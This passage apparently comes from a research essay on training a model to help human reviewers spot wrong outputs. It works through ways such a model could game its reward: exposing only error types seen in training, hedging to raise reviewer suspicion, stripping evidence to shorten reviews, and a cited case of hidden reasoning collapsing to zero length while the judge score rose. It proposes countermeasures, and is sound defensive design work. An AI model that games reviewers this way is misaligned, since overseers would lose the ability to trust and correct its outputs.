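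Using several different stand-ins should help. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), models learned to write reasoning that other "listener" models could follow. This made the reasoning reflect the model's answer more faithfully, but the improvement was much smaller when all the listeners were of one type and disappeared when there was only one listener. People would still have to judge a sample of outputs in every round.

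Finally, the company would test the trained writer with reviewers who had never seen its outputs and on types of error left out of training. It would adopt the writer only if those reviewers had a higher d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier, than reviewers of the untrained writer's outputs.

### How a model could exploit it

The writer might learn to expose only the kinds of error in its training data. Suppose that data contains no omissions, and training raises the share of other errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 90%. Suppose also that reviewers come to expect errors to stand out, so they search less and catch 25% of omissions instead of 40%. If omissions make up more than two thirds of real errors, reviewers now catch fewer errors overall than before. A test without omissions would show only the improvement.

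The prover-verifier game nearly failed in a similar way. By the end of the first round, a tiny model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly by their style, so the verifier could have learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. In the last round, the tiny model did no better than chance. Under a different reward, the styles stayed distinct and training went worse. The company could run the same check by testing whether a model too small to understand the outputs can still pick out the wrong ones.

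A model could increase its reward by hedging everything, even if the warnings don help reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose reviewers are too trusting at first and reject 40% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, for a reward of 0.35. A general warning that only makes them more suspicious could move these figures to 76% and 24%, raising the reward to 0.52. If only 5% of outputs were wrong in practice, reviewers who saw the warning would catch about two more errors per hundred outputs but reject 18 more good ones.

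The proposal should therefore be changed so that reviewers rate how suspicious each output looks, and the writer is rewarded when the wrong output in a pair gets the higher rating. In the example, that would happen about 84% of the time with or without the warning, so hedging would not increase the writer's reward. The verifier's loss in the prover-verifier game compares pairs for a similar purpose.

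The writer could also avoid hard claims, for example by explaining the retry loop without mentioning duplicate payments. The company could penalise outputs that skip any item on a list of requirements written in advance, but this works only for requirements somebody has thought of.

If the penalty for reviewing time always rewards a shorter review, the writer could learn to remove evidence that a careful reviewer needs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model whose judge never saw its hidden reasoning. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the score from the judge improved. The developers recommend penalising such a quantity only when it leaves an acceptable range. For code review, the writer could lose points when a review takes more than ten minutes but gain nothing by cutting it from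 five minutes to one.

The labels are the hardest part to fix. If the company's tests miss the double payment, the faulty retry loop will be labeled correct in the training data. Training then rewards the writer when reviewers trust the loop and penalizes the writer when a sharp reviewer objects. For errors that nobody has found, the proposed objective reverts to training for approval.

### What each remedy would have to train

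Someone who wants models to state their uncertainty would train them to report higher confidence in right outputs than in wrong ones, using the combined reward that Damani and colleagues tested. They would also have to show that these scores improve reviewers' decisions, since even well-calibrated scores have often failed to help people.

To show reviewers useful alternatives, a developer would train a model to write criticisms, as OpenAI's CriticGPT does, or rival answers. Training would reward the model for making reviewers more suspicious of wrong outputs than of right ones. It would also have to penalize the model for the time people lose on invented flaws, or the model could get a higher reward by objecting more often.

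The nearest existing method for checkable claims is the translator, with a changed reward for wrong answers. The translator would have to learn to tie each claim to a source or test that someone else can confirm, and to cover every requirement on the list. Both Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee used maths problems with a single known answer, but an auditor's report contains many claims, some of which may be partly right.

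How easily reviewers can override a model depends mostly on forms, deadlines and who gets blamed, which training the model won't change. But training could change how the model responds when a reviewer objects. A developer could collect valid and mistaken objections to the same kinds of output, then reward the model for conceding the valid ones and answering the mistaken ones with a test the reviewer can run.
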